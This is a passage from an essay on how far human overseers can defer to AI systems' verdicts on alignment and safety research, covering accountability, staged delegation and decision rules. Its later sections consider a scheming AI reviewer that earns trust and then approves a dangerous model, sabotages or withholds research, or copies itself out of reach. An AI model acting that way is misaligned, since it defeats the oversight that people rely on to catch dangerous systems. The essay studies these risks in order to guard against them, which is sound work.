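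A reviewer replies below Wentworth's post that ideas are easier to check than to invent. Otherwise, the reviewer argues, someone who had completely solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else. This is partly right, since many researchers can find flaws in a safety method they could not have invented. But the argument applies to ideas that people can follow, so it gives little support to an unexplained verdict. The reviewer also concedes that a reckless company might consult its own AI and carry out the reckless plan it suggests.

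Wentworth proposes that overseers learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. The worked example supports this. If the overseer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, verdicts on which the two agree are right 94% of the time instead of 90%, which is comfortably above the threshold when *C* is nine times *B*.

A harder version of the objection is that a system trained on supervisors' ratings will probably learn the mistakes that all the supervisors share. One possible answer is to train the system on how good researchers change their minds instead of on what they currently believe. If it responds to new evidence as sensibly as the best of them, it might eventually reach conclusions that none of them has reached. The company would then hand over work in stages. A system that had proved reliable on a month's work would help build and test one that could be trusted with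 two months' work, and so on. No single step would require the company to trust a system with work very different from what it had already done.

Eight doublings turn one month into about 21 years. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving good judgment, all eight succeed only 66% of the time. The plan therefore needs each system to notice and repair the faults of the one before. Redwood Research hopes that a system with good enough judgment would do this, so that small faults shrink over time. It is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how good the first system would have to be. Supervisors would also have to judge whether the first system revises its conclusions sensibly. They can test this on questions that evidence later settles, but it is harder to judge its response to a purely conceptual argument. The plan makes the supervisors' ignorance matter less, but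 they still have to choose the first system well.

### Reliability and accountability

Another objection is that delegation requires trust, which is more than a belief that someone is usually right. In the physics collaboration Hardwig describes, members accepted numbers they had not checked, partly because a colleague would have to answer for a false one. An AI system has no reputation or career to lose. On this view, people can rely on it for small tasks whose results they can check, but they should not delegate important judgments to it, because they cannot trust it as they trust a colleague.

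Accountability gives people a reason to be careful and helps others find and correct mistakes. A company can arrange some of this for an AI system without deciding whether the system is a moral agent. It can require stable behaviour on similar cases, keep records of every verdict, and ensure that people can correct the system or shut it down. These measures work well for experiments, because mistakes come to light. They help much less with a safety verdict, where a mistake may never be discovered, but human accountability is also weaker in that situation. Someone at the company should still answer for each decision to act on a verdict, because otherwise people could blame the system for their own choices.

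### If the system might mislead on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that wrong verdicts are honest mistakes. A system that makes honest mistakes doesn't treat the most important cases differently, so its record on ordinary cases is some evidence of how it will do on important ones. A system that wanted to mislead people could give excellent verdicts for years and then a false one when that would best serve its own goals.

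Suppose a company's AI reviewer has been right in 99% of 1,000 minor cases, but the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the reviewer is waiting to approve a dangerous model. If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the review, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that it is safe to 94%. That chance would be 99% if the company were certain the reviewer was honest. Another thousand correct verdicts on minor cases would not reduce the 5%, because a deceptive reviewer would give those too. The company needs evidence that an honest reviewer would be more likely to produce than a deceptive one.

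Redwood Research recommends discounting a system's own argument that humans should defer to it, since a deceptive system would also make a convincing argument. It also doubts that behavioural tests would expose a system that was trying to pass them, so for most of its discussion it assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means.

Carlsmith points out that human methods of reviewing science have rarely had to withstand widespread sabotage. Reviewers can look for honest mistakes where people usually make them, but a saboteur can choose places where nobody looks. A scheming system could also withhold good research it was able to do, and the company might never notice. Carlsmith concludes that if people cannot trust the process, they need a much stronger check of the output. He is therefore more hopeful about getting experimental research than conceptual research from a scheming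 system.

If deception is a serious possibility, an approval that nobody can explain should count for very little, because it comes with no output to check. A rejection deserves more attention, because the company risks only a delay by acting on it. A single bad recommendation to switch experiments would also do limited harm, but a system that made many could gradually steer a research programme away from whatever might expose it.

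### Practices for partial deference

Most overseers will have to defer on some questions and not on others. Several practices can make this safer:

Before seeing the result, the team should write down its own verdict and the AI system's, with a level of confidence for each. People who already know a result easily convince themselves that they expected it. The log also provides the figures the decision rule needs, which are how often each is right and how often both are wrong on the same question.

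A company should estimate *B*, *C* and the cost of waiting before it hears the verdict. Otherwise it can adjust them until the rule allows what it already wanted to do.

**An overseer should prefer steps that people can reverse.** A limited release might bring half the benefit of a full one and a ninth of the harm. If a full release requires 90% confidence, the limited one requires only 67%. This lower threshold applies only if the company could undo the limited release. A model could behave well with a thousand users only until it got wider access, and the company could not recall a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

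**A short test is worth running when it could change the decision.** Suppose the team and its assistant disagree about switching experiments, and a five-hour pilot would point to the better choice 80% of the time. If the team switches only when the pilot supports it, its average saving rises from 26 hours to 43, a gain well above the five hours the pilot takes. When the team and the assistant already agree on switching, the pilot is a waste of time, because switching would still be 70% likely to be right even if the pilot result went against it.

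An AI system may be better than people at estimating the chance that a model is dangerous, but that does not entitle it to decide how much danger people should accept. Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world, and suggests they might also make the largest strategic choices, with AI advice. It doubts that this would make deferring on everything else much safer. If an AI system supplies all the evidence and arguments, the person who signs off may only be approving its verdict. People therefore need to keep doing some research themselves, including some that an AI system could do better, so that they can still recognise when its advice is bad.
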